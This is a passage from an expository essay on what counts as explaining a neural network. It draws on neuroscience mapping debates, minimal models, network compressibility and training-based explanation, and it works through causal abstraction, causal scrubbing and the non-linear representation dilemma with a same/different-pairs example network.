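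The cause was the activation function, the nonlinear step at the end of each unit. Before that step, the units' totals in one network were close to a linear function of the totals in another. The nonlinear step disturbed this relationship, and the totals in the next layer restored it. Thobani and colleagues therefore built a map that undoes the activation function, applies a linear map to the totals and then reapplies the activation function. This predicted activations much better. A far more flexible seven-layer network trained on a million examples did not do substantially better than this map, and it was worse at telling different layers apart.

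An approximate version of the new map again beat the linear one in recordings from 31 mice, but not in human brain scans, perhaps because the scans are too coarse to show the effect.

The direction of the map also matters. Most earlier studies predicted brain activity from the model. A model can do well on this test even if it contains many features that the brain lacks, because the map can give those features a weight of zero. When Thobani and colleagues used linear maps to predict human brain scans from several models, the models scored about equally, but their scores differed greatly when the scans were used to predict the models' activations. This weakens the earlier evidence for convolutional networks, since much of it consists of linear predictions from model to brain.

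### What a successful run shows

Cao and Yamins argue that if a model runs successfully, it has kept features that are causally sufficient for the behaviour. This is convincing when someone starts from a known mechanism and removes detail. If the simplified version still recognises cats, the removed details weren't needed for that. Even then, success doesn't show whether the remaining parts are needed, because a model with a hundred idle components would run just as well as one without them.

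Engineers trained the vision networks from random starting weights rather than building them by simplifying a brain. The networks' success shows that the factors inside them are enough to recognise objects, but the brain may use quite different ones.

Cao and Yamins give the example of a seven-layer network trained to imitate a detailed biophysical model of a single pyramidal neuron from the cortex. The network accurately predicted the cell's output on inputs it had not seen in training. But its layers don't correspond to subsystems of the cell, and its units don't correspond to molecules or groups of molecules. One could force a correspondence by treating the whole network as one box and the whole cell as another, but then neither description would run.

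The same problem arises for vision. According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with one large enough hidden layer can approximate anything that a deep network computes. It could in principle pass every behavioural test and still have nothing that corresponds to the sequence of visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT. Cao and Yamins reject such a network because the map from it to a monkey's brain would be nothing like the map between two monkeys' brains. In both cases, the mapping requirement excludes a wrong model that would have been accepted if running it were the only test.

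Still, a successful run on a hard task is stronger evidence of a similar mechanism than one on an easy task, since there may be fewer ways to do a hard task well. Networks trained only to give accurate final answers make many of the same mistakes as humans and monkeys, and their intermediate layers predict neural responses in V4. In a companion paper, Cao and Yamins develop the idea that a demanding task shapes whatever system learns to solve it. This gives some reason to expect similar mechanisms in networks and brains, but checking whether they are similar requires looking inside both.

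### Explanations that leave out the mechanism

Some philosophers object that 3M sets the wrong requirement. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that some good explanations work because they omit the mechanism. Her example begins with Hodgkin's experiments on crab neurons, published in 1948. The neurons he called class I fired slowly when he injected a weak current, and their firing rate rose smoothly as he increased the current. Class II neurons stayed silent until the current reached a higher level, then fired at a rate that hardly changed.

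Neuroscientists have since found class I behaviour in rats, crustaceans and most neurons of the mammalian cortex. This similarity needs explaining because the cells differ greatly in their molecular make-up. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of ion channel.

Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell provided the central part of an answer in 1986. They proved that a whole family of models of class I neurons, all of which switch from rest to firing in the same mathematical way, can be transformed into a single equation:

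θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here r represents the input current, θ is a position on a circle, and θ′ is the rate at which that position changes. Each trip around the circle is one firing of the neuron. If r = 1, the right-hand side is always 2, so θ keeps circling and the neuron fires regularly. If r = −1, the right-hand side is −2 cos θ, which is zero at two points on the circle. θ settles at one of them, and the neuron stays at rest.

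This model doesn't satisfy 3M. The variable θ represents the state of the whole cell and doesn't correspond to any channel or ion. The model's only dependency is between the input and the overall behaviour, which Craver would call a black box. Adding the details of a rat neuron would make the model worse, because it would no longer apply to the crab.

Ross draws on the philosopher Robert Batterman, who distinguishes asking why a particular system behaves as it does from asking why many different systems behave in the same way. Batterman answers the second question with "minimal models", which keep only what the systems share, together with a mathematical demonstration that the other details don't matter. Ross considers the demonstration essential because the equation alone might only describe class I firing, while the proof that many detailed models reduce to it explains why the behaviour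 is so common.

The equation is also short, and anyone can run it for a new value of r. It therefore does well on the compressive and runnable standards, even though it doesn't refer to any component of a cell.

In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) defend the mechanist view by denying that 3M demands every detail, or that more detail always makes a better explanation. They say 3M only separates models that reveal something about a mechanism from those that redescribe what it does. The ideal gas law, for instance, helps explain why a balloon popped when heated with a hairdryer, but it can't explain why gases expand when heated, because that is the regularity it states.

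This is a reasonable reading of 3M, but Kaplan did express the view Ross attacks when he wrote in 2011 that adding mechanistically relevant details to a model correspondingly improves the explanation. Siegel and Craver's clarification also leaves the question about the crab and the rat unanswered.

Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, takes up that question with examples from physics and biology. One is a very simple simulation that reproduces the flow of real fluids using particles that hop around a hexagonal grid and collide. Batterman and his co-author Collin Rice hold that it explains because there is a story about why most features of real fluids are irrelevant. Povich objects that their mathematical technique shows *that* the details are irrelevant without showing *why*. In his view, the simulation explains because it accurately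 represents what fluid flow depends on, namely that particles affect only their neighbours, their number and total momentum stay constant, and no direction is special. The simulation doesn't apply to liquid crystals, which often have rod-shaped particles that favour a direction.

Povich keeps the link between explanation and accurate representation, but he concedes that strictly mechanistic accounts probably can't cover these cases, and he drops the requirement that every dependence be causal. For Ross's neurons, the relevant shared feature would presumably be the way they switch from rest to firing.

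Both kinds of question arise for artificial networks. The early layers of many image networks learn filters that resemble the edge detectors of V1. Tracing the circuit in one network would show how its filters work, but not why differently trained networks end up with similar ones. 3M suits the question of how a single network works, as does Ayonrinde and Jaburi's proposed definition of mechanistic interpretability.

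### Whether the networks explain vision

Philosophers and neuroscientists, including Craver, recently revisited the original dispute. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues conclude that the title question is ill-posed (DNNs are deep neural networks). People who answer it differently often mean different things by "explain". Some require an accurate account of the causal structure, while others accept an inaccurate model if it improves understanding. In *On the Role of Theory and Modeling in Neuroscience*, Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues even count a description, such as an equation that relates a neuron's firing to an animal's position, as one kind of explanation.

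Colaço and colleagues also ask researchers to specify which aspect of vision they want to explain, since a model of object recognition may not explain colour vision. Researchers should then say which features of the model they attribute to the brain. Few people think the brain learns by the procedure engineers use to train networks, so a biologically implausible training procedure is no objection to a model of recognition. But many claim that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, and here Colaço and colleagues cite a result that counts against Cao and Yamins. Sexton and Love mapped recorded brain activity onto the layers of a network and checked how well the network could then categorise images. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it to a high layer.

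Colaço and colleagues suggest asking how much explanatory information a model provides, instead of whether it explains. A question of degree fits the evidence on vision better than a yes-or-no question, but it makes the dispute harder to settle because they offer no way to measure explanatory information.

Their last guideline distinguishes two complaints that people often confuse: that a network is itself hard to understand, and that it is hard to understand how the network's activations relate to firing rates in the brain. Research on how networks work internally helps with the first complaint but does little for the second.

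### When the target is itself a network

Suppose someone offers an exact copy of an artificial network as an explanation of it. Like the file of weights, the copy runs and contains every internal cause of the output, so it satisfies both clauses of 3M. It also passes the test of transform similarity under the strictest possible map, which pairs each unit with its counterpart in the original. Thobani and colleagues took a whole population of similarly trained networks as the target, but that would not exclude the copy either, because the copy would match the other members exactly as well as the original does.

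Yet the copy is as hard to understand as the original. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistaken belief that describing a model as matrix multiplication or next-word prediction settles what it is doing.

Neuroscientists can ignore the problem of exact copies because nobody can copy a brain. Any model they build has to leave out nearly everything about the real tissue, so it is informative when the model still works. A neural network can be copied exactly with one command, so a successful run of the copy is no evidence that anyone has explained the network.

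Runnability is still useful as a minimum requirement because it rules out explanations too vague to predict anything. It also lets researchers test an explanation directly by replacing part of the network, such as an attention head, with a short program and checking whether the network still works.

To exclude the copy, Cao and Yamins would have to rely on other parts of their account, such as their preference for the least detailed description that still predicts the behaviour. This preference is a form of the compressive standard. But removing a single idle unit from the copy would make it less detailed without helping anyone understand the network better. The preference is useful only if researchers can get close to the least detailed description, and they don't know in advance how short that is.

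Cao and Yamins require an explanation to be intelligible, or "cognitively manipulable", as a separate condition from being mechanistic. They also warn that the brain may have no concise algorithmic description, because selection for performance need not produce simple steps with clear meanings. Training also selects for performance. If trained networks are like brains in this respect, even the shortest program that reproduces a network's behaviour may be too long for anyone to follow.

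## Tic-tac-toe, Go and image recognition: whether a trained network has a short description

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in 2019 that any program that does what a trained network does will probably be too long to follow. Their paper *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* compares tic-tac-toe, Go and object recognition in images.

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. The number of rules depends on how much each one includes. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 program applies eight in order: win if possible, block an opponent who is about to win, make a fork (two threats at once), prevent a fork, take the centre, take the corner opposite the opponent's, take any other corner, and take a side. Either list fits on an index card and covers every game.

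Nobody knows a list like this for Go. Lillicrap and Kording think object recognition is in the same position. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about many kinds of object in many scenes. In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand how a system performs a task, a person needs a description that is short enough to grasp and complete enough to perform the task.
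2. Recognising objects or playing Go well takes a great deal of knowledge, which comes from a world that doesn't reduce to a few rules.
3. A trained network holds this knowledge in its weights.
4. So a description that performs the task must contain the knowledge too, and will be too long to grasp.
5. The code that sets up and trains the network is short.
6. So what people can understand is the training recipe.

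If the first four steps are right, the compressive and runnable standards conflict for any network that does something hard. A description of an object-recognition network that is short enough for people to grasp will no longer recognise objects when run. The argument depends most on the second step, which is partly an empirical claim about how small a working network can be.

### How small an image network can be

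The 2019 paper's figures on shrinking image networks are now out of date, and the paper itself cited one exception to the general picture. In that exception, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) compressed networks that classify ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The compressed networks were small enough to give the first non-trivial guarantee of accuracy on new photographs for networks of a realistic design. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) then found that large models can be compressed much further than anyone had shown.

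Dhayalkar (2026), in *Kilobyte Models*, goes further still on small tasks. Training adjusts a short list of numbers z instead of the weights, and a fixed formula expands the list into all the weights θ. Leaving out a very small correction, the formula is

θ = tanh(W₀z + b₀)

where W₀ is a huge table of random numbers and b₀ is the network's random starting point. A computer can regenerate both from a single integer, so one has to store only that integer and z.

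One of these networks has 105,866 weights and normally takes up about 423,000 bytes. The short version takes up 2,060 bytes, about as much as a page of typed text, and classifies 98.6% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.0% for the ordinary network. The gap is wider on harder data. On small pictures of clothing, the short version scores 89.1% and the ordinary network 91.1%. In predicting forest type from 54 measurements, a network of about a million weights scores 86.6% when compressed to 8 kilobytes and 96.1% at full size.

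The second step is therefore wrong about handwritten digits if we count description length in bytes. It may still be right about ordinary photographs, since Dhayalkar did not train an ImageNet classifier from scratch in this way. A 4-kilobyte add-on adapted an existing ImageNet network to distinguish 37 breeds of cat and dog with 88.4% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for full retraining. But the add-on works only with the original network, which holds most of the knowledge and takes up 94 megabytes.

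These results also don't show that an ordinary trained network has a short description. Dhayalkar's training looks for a new network among those the formula can produce, and like a distilled copy, this network may work differently inside. When Dhayalkar simply rounded each weight of the fully retrained pet classifier to four bits, its accuracy fell to 2.9%, close to guessing.

### Short for whom, and short for what

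Nobody can learn anything about digits by reading Dhayalkar's 2,060 bytes. Each number in z affects every weight in the network, so a reader can't tell what changing one of them would do. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) discusses Kostić and Khalifa's criterion that a representation is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. Unlike the bytes, the tic-tac-toe rules meet this criterion, because anyone can see that a player who drops the blocking rule will start to lose. In the first step of the argument, "short" therefore has to mean short for a person, so results about bytes can't refute it.

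A short program can take too long for any computer to run. A few lines of code would play Go perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. The same code solves tic-tac-toe instantly, but no computer could finish the calculation for Go. So the claim that Go has no short description holds only for descriptions that run in a reasonable time.

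A chess endgame table records the outcome of every position with a few pieces left, calculated in advance by a simple but long-running algorithm. In *challenge know everything that the best go bot knows about*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant asks what it would mean to understand such a table fully, beyond understanding that algorithm. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's view. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies that the tables are a fairly simple case if the goal is an object that may be gigantic but is readable wherever one looks, with entries such as "position X is a win for white".

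Christiano's version separates stored facts from the procedure that uses them. A telephone directory doesn't compress well, but anyone can understand how to look up a number in it. If a network consisted of a simple procedure and a large store of facts, one could explain the procedure in a page, attach the facts as a table and run the two together. In Wilkenfeld's sum, L(H) would be small and L(D | H) large. Some of the length of a network's description comes from stored facts about particular examples. Zhou and colleagues found that the more a network overfits, meaning that it fits accidents of its training examples, the more bits it takes to describe.

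A network may not keep facts and procedure separate. In a footnote, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* invites readers to write a function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values, and says that people invented deep learning because this is difficult. Nobody can say which part of such a function is the procedure and which part is a list of facts about fur and ears.

Language models are evidence that the world can be compressed to some extent. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) explains that any model that predicts text can also compress it, and the better the predictions, the shorter the compressed text. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build today's models, concludes that a network that compresses its data well must extract the rules behind the data. If he is right, the network contains regularities that researchers could find, though there may be far too many for one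 person to learn.

An explanation might also be allowed to make mistakes. The philosopher Chirimuuta, in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that the more accurately a model predicts a neural system, the less understanding it tends to give. The edge detectors of the visual area V1 are a good example. Cao and Yamins describe how neuroscientists approximate them with Gabor filters, which have a one-line formula. Up to a constant factor, and keeping only the real part, it is

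g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2) · cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ))

The cosine produces stripes, with f setting their spacing and θ their direction, and the exponential fades them out away from the centre. We can see without running anything that a set of filters with no vertical stripes would be bad at detecting vertical edges. Deep networks predict the responses of V1 neurons substantially better, but nobody can work out the networks' behaviour this way.

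How much error is tolerable depends on the task. A slightly wrong set of filters still finds most edges, but a description of a Go program that gets 95 moves out of 100 right may lose every game because of the other five. Batterman's minimal models also leave out detail, but they aren't expected to perform a task such as playing Go.

Lillicrap and Kording's conclusion is about a whole network performing its whole task. Most explanations in mechanistic interpretability cover a narrower behaviour. One example is the short description of the curve circuit in InceptionV1, from which a researcher rebuilt the circuit by hand. The second step counts against the hope of combining such explanations into a short account of everything the network can do, but not against the individual explanations.

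### Explaining a network by its training

The alternative is to explain a network by its objective (what training rewards), its architecture and its learning rule. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the same approach may work for brains, whose rules of development and learning could be much easier to understand than the connections those rules produce. They would like neuroscientists to focus on the rules.

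Cao and Yamins work out how this could count as explanation in their companion paper on intelligibility. They too see no good reason to expect a short formula for a trained network, but one can still ask why the network turned out as it did, as biologists ask what a fin is for. Their simplest case is a one-layer network that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996. Training rewarded it for reproducing its input while keeping its total activation low, and it developed filters resembling Gabor filters, although nobody had built them in. This suggests that V1 has edge detectors because they represent natural images economically.

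This kind of answer works only if the objective has few solutions. Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. The harder task then can't have more solutions, and it will usually have fewer. They call this the contravariance principle. Many different networks can tell a circle from a square on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so any two that succeed are more likely to be alike. Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology, but it suggests a problem with the usual scientific practice of starting with the simplest version of a task, since that version is the most likely to have many unrelated solutions. Using a network only just large enough for the task also reduces the number of possible solutions.

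Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems. One concerns two networks whose activity is related by a linear map plus a constant, both at a given layer and at the next. Let d be the number of units in that layer of the first network, and m the smallest number whose nonlinear step the task makes indispensable. Under some further assumptions, the share of units in the first network that match a single unit in the second, apart from a change of scale, is at least

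m / d

If the task needs 80 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% of the units in a layer of 100 have a counterpart, but only 8% in a layer of 1,000. The guarantee is therefore strongest for networks of nearly minimal size and weak for most modern networks, which are much larger than their tasks require.

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) argues that a task and a few biological facts are enough to predict the responses of single neurons. These facts include that neurons can't fire at negative rates and have limited energy.

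*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the most ambitious current form of the approach, proposes a "learning mechanics" that would predict coarse statistics of training and of the resulting networks. One example is the scaling laws, which describe how a network's error on new data falls as a power law in its size, the amount of data and the computing power used for training. Nobody can yet derive the exponents from the data and the architecture.

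Another example has a partial derivation. Suppose that, along one direction, the loss (the error that training reduces) is sw²/2, where w is the distance from the minimum and s is the curvature. One step of training with learning rate η changes w to

w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w

If s is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1 and each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that used the whole training set at every step, the largest curvature rose during training until it reached about 2/η, and then stayed close to it. Researchers can change η, train again and check whether the curvature settles near the new 2/η.

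### What a recipe leaves out

The curvature result is short and correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. But the intervention is on the training procedure, whereas the causal standard requires factors inside the trained network. The curvature also doesn't show what the network has learned. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* acknowledges this and predicts that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. It leaves those questions to mechanistic interpretability, comparing that field to biology and learning mechanics to physics.

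A recipe can also be run, since carrying it out produces a network that does the task. But that paper's version has four ingredients, and the fourth is the training data. Lillicrap and Kording's 100 lines of code don't include the photographs. The code needs them to produce a network that recognises anything, and including them makes the recipe far longer than the network's file of weights. The recipe is short only because it leaves out the knowledge that, by their own second step, doesn't compress, so the conflict between the two standards still applies to it.

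A recipe also can't explain why a particular network gives a particular answer. Suppose engineers train two networks with the same code on the same photographs, but from different random starting weights, and only one network labels a certain husky a wolf. Their shared recipe can't account for the difference. If the recipe also included the starting weights and the order of the photographs, someone could repeat the training exactly and reproduce the mistake, but they would know no more about what in the picture caused it.

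We can still use the recipe to investigate some useful questions about single answers. For example, we could remove all the wolves photographed in snow, retrain the network, and see whether it still labels the husky a wolf. If the mistake disappeared, we would know that those photographs contributed to it, but not what the network had learned from them or which of its units respond to snow. To find that out, we would have to intervene on the trained network itself.

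## A network that checks whether pairs are equal: testing an explanation by intervention

An intervention on a trained network tests an explanation only if the explanation predicts what the intervention will do. Researchers usually get such predictions by writing the explanation as a small algorithm. They make a change in the algorithm and the corresponding change in the network, then check whether the two still give the same answer. To match the changes, they have to decide which activations in the network stand for which variable in the algorithm, and with enough freedom in that decision, almost any algorithm passes the test.

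Much of this work uses a puzzle that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects, each either the same or different, and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. For two diamonds and two smiling faces, the answer is yes. It is also yes for a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one, because the objects within each pair differ. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it. Some researchers thought the task required explicit symbols and that neural networks would never generalise on it properly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the task in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to ask what it takes for a network to carry out a particular algorithm.

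### A circuit and a network that agree

A causal model has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from other variables. Geiger and his co-authors' candidate algorithm is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1, and three gates:

B₁ = [a₁ = a₂]

B₂ = [a₃ = a₄]

C = [B₁ = B₂]

The square brackets mean 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Running the model means computing the variables in order, from the inputs to C. Intervening on it means replacing a mechanism with a constant. If we fix B₂ at 1, for example, it no longer depends on a₃ and a₄, but C still depends on B₂.

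The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The units in the first hidden layer compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

so h₁ and h₂ are both zero when the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 when it doesn't. The second hidden layer computes

k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

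k₃ = h₁ + h₂

k₄ = h₃ + h₄

and the output is

y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

To compare the two models, we need a translation between them. Each xᵢ corresponds to aᵢ. The pair h₁ and h₂ corresponds to B₁, which is 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise, and h₃ and h₄ correspond to B₂ in the same way. The output y corresponds to C, which is 1 ("same relation") if y = 0 and 0 if y is positive. The four k units correspond to nothing in the circuit.

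On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs and the second matches. The network computes h₁ = 1 and zero for the other three h units, so k₁ = 1, k₃ = 1 and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which translates to C = 0. The circuit also gives C = 0, because B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1. If both pairs differ, as in (1, 0, 1, 0), then k₁ and k₂ are zero, the total before the last step is −1.98, and y is 0, which is also correct.

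For an interchange intervention, we keep (1, 0, 0, 0) as the base input and take (1, 1, 0, 0) as the source. On the source input, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If we insert those values into the run on the base input, every h unit is 0 and so is y, which translates to C = 1. In the circuit, B₁ takes the value 1 from the source, B₂ stays at 1, and C becomes 1. The intervention changes the answer from "different" to "same" in both the network and the circuit.

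The general condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, which is the low-level model, and H is the circuit, which is the high-level model. Lᵢ is the network after an intervention i. Run gives the values of all of a model's variables. The function τ translates a state of the network into a state of the circuit, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the circuit. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the circuit and run the circuit. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if both sides are equal for every intervention that ω covers.

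The translation need not cover every state of the network. Suppose we set h₁ and h₂ to 0.5 while the second pair matches. The two units are equal, so B₁ = 1 and the circuit gives C = 1. But h₁ + h₂ is 1, so the network returns 0.01, which means "different". No input made of 0s and 1s produces those values, and Geiger and colleagues let the translation leave such states out. The claim that the network implements the circuit therefore covers only the states the network reaches on real inputs and mixtures of those states.

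The equation by itself also doesn't show where in the network each high-level variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under all matched interventions even if nothing identifies those locations. The example avoids this problem by giving each variable of the circuit a separate group of units. Researchers call this stricter relation a constructive abstraction.

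### Finding the variables in a trained network

Geiger's team built this network by hand. When he and other co-authors trained networks on the task, the networks learned to generalise, but no group of units behaved like B₁ or B₂. Training tends to spread information over many units. For example, if one unit holds p + q and another holds p − q, neither holds p, but half their sum equals p.

The team found the circuit's variables after rotating the space of activations, which means describing a layer by new coordinates that are weighted sums of its units. A function that converts activations into new coordinates in this way is called an alignment map, written φ. It must be reversible, because an intervention uses it in both directions:

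1. Run the network on the base input up to the chosen layer, and apply φ to the activations there.
2. Do the same for the source input.
3. Replace the base input's coordinates for B₁ with the source input's.
4. Apply φ in reverse to get back to ordinary activations, and run the rest of the network from there.

Nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so a computer searches for it. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts φ so that the network's answers after interventions match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then test the result on interventions the search did not use. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

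Even a score of 100% doesn't prove that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, because the score compares only final answers. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Erik and colleagues give the extreme example of a network whose output never changes. Any explanation that outputs the same constant would score perfectly, whatever internal steps it describes. It also matters how many variables a test changes at once. Suppose a network runs several copies of one computation and takes a majority vote. Changing a single copy never alters the answer, so an explanation that gives each copy a different, invented job can pass if researchers change only one copy at a time. Early versions of the method changed one variable at a time, and later ones change several together.

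A score below 100% also needs interpretation. A trained network might follow the circuit except on one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as identical. A circuit that included this exception would match the network better. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the plain circuit may still be the better explanation, since it is simpler and lets us call the network's output for that pair a mistake. But preferring it for these reasons means accepting a less accurate causal model.

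### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a related test called causal scrubbing. It also swaps activations between inputs, but it makes only the swaps that should have no effect if the explanation is right. In the circuit, all that matters about the first pair in (1, 0, 0, 0) is that its members differ. A researcher may therefore replace h₁ and h₂ with their values on (0, 1, 1, 1), where the first pair also differs. The values change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, but their sum is still 1 and y is still 0.01, so the circuit passes. Any part of the network that is irrelevant under the explanation can take its value from a random input. If the network does worse after many such swaps, the explanation has left something out.

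An interchange intervention can test a prediction that the answer will change, while causal scrubbing, as Redwood published it, tests only predictions that the answer will stay the same. Erik and colleagues describe an "explanation" that scrubbing therefore accepts, in which every node stores everything it receives. It treats all information as relevant, so it permits no swaps and can never fail under scrubbing, but interchange interventions reject it. Scrubbing also averages the outputs over all inputs before comparing them, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

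Causal scrubbing is the more demanding test in another respect, because it treats each path through the network separately. Suppose component A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and the output depends on B and C. In the ordinary network, B has one value at a time, so the output can combine information from at most two different inputs. Under scrubbing, the copy of B that feeds the output can come from one input, the copy that feeds C from another, and the value of A that feeds C directly from a third. This can expose errors that ordinary interchange interventions miss, but the number of paths, and so the computation required, can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

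### Why a free choice of map makes the test empty

Both tests depend on a prior decision about what corresponds to what. Geiger and colleagues use a second circuit for the equality task to show how much that decision can hide. The circuit has a variable D₁ = [a₁ = a₂] and a variable D₂ that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂ and does not depend on D₁, and no variable represents whether a₃ = a₄.

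But we can define one by setting B₂ = [D₁ = D₂]. This always gives B₂ the right value. For example, if D₂ indicates that both pairs show the same relation and D₁ indicates that the first pair matches, then the second pair must match too. Under this translation, the second circuit counts as an implementation of the first. But intervening to set B₁ to 1 requires two changes to the second circuit. We have to set D₁ to 1 and, because nothing depends on D₁, also rewire D₂ so that it compares only a₃ and a₄.

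The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we can pair physical states with computational states however we like, the claim that an object carries out a computation becomes trivial. David Chalmers and others replied that the object's parts must also stand in the right causal relations, and many people hoped this requirement would solve the problem.

It isn't, according to a theorem by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation, so they allowed it to be any reversible function, however contorted. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, for all interventions that insert values from real inputs. The theorem has five conditions:

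- One could list the possible inputs one after another, as with texts or digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give it.
- The network is large enough for each variable in the algorithm to have a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
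- The network answers every input correctly.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter's team proved that the condition on information almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. They also tried 1.28 million inputs on a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

The proof relies on how much information one real number can hold. The inputs can be listed, so the states they produce at each layer can be listed too, whereas the real numbers are too numerous to list. The map can therefore give each state new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the whole state and the input that produced it. The coordinate labelled B₁ then acts as a serial number for the input, and a table can give the value of B₁ for each serial number.

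An interchange intervention then replaces one of an input's serial numbers with one from another input. No normal run produces this mixture, so the reversed map can send it to any activations we choose. We choose activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. The conditions guarantee that such activations exist. Tiny changes to them leave the answer the same, so there are always unused ones for the next mixture. The proof repeats this layer by layer.

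In the equality task, such a map would detect that B₁ came from (1, 1, 0, 0) and everything else from (1, 0, 0, 0), retrieve the circuit's answer, "same", and supply activations that lead to it, so the network would contribute very little. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training could find such a map.

### Learned maps and untrained networks

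Their experiments show that training can get surprisingly close. They first trained a network with three layers of 16 units on the equality task, with each object represented by four numbers, and it answered over 99% of cases correctly. They then compared maps of different power. The weakest used the units as they are, the next allowed rotations, and the most powerful was a neural network of up to ten layers that can run in reverse.

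With rotations, the accuracy for the three-gate circuit dropped substantially in the third layer, but with the powerful map it was close to perfect in every layer. From the rotation result alone, a researcher would naturally conclude that the network has used B₁ and B₂ by the third layer and no longer keeps them. The powerful map also reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

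The exception was an algorithm that stores the first object unchanged and does all the comparing in a single later step. Its score stayed around 50% with every map, about what guessing would achieve. This result is consistent with the theorem. When Sutter's team cut the training set for the map from 1.28 million interventions to 1,000, the map fitted over 99% of them, which suggests that it was too small for the full set.

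The second set of experiments used a task for language models called indirect object identification. A text introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango in a bar, and the text breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word is "Juana". The task became a standard test case after Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for it in GPT-2 small, an early language model.

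The algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tested has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. If A and B are the two people in order of appearance, the text about the mango has the pattern ABBA, because Kristi is the giver and Juana the recipient. In the pattern ABAB, the roles would be reversed. The algorithm answers A for ABBA and B for ABAB. If the model implements this algorithm, replacing the variable with its value from an ABAB text should switch the model's answer to "Kristi".

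They tried this on four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task. With a powerful map, the algorithm matched all four models perfectly even before training, when their weights were still random. The largest model started to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect score at every stage from the start.

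These scores can't reflect an algorithm inside the untrained models, since those models can't do the task. The map must have learned to do the task itself, using a random network to get information about the text and to turn activations into names. Neuroscientists face a milder form of this problem when they choose a map between a model and a brain.

### Which maps to allow

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps scored close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

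Better evidence comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter's team used a task with three pairs of objects, in which the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks the same for the middle and last pairs, and then tests whether either result is true. Another checks the middle pair on its own, checks whether the first or last pair matches, and combines the two results. The team trained one network to use the first algorithm in its second layer. With a linear map, that algorithm scored nearly perfectly in that layer, while the other scored only about 75%. When they trained a network to use the second algorithm instead, the linear map again gave the higher score to the algorithm the network was trained to use. The non-linear map gave both algorithms almost the same score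 in both networks, so its scores did not show which algorithm each network used.

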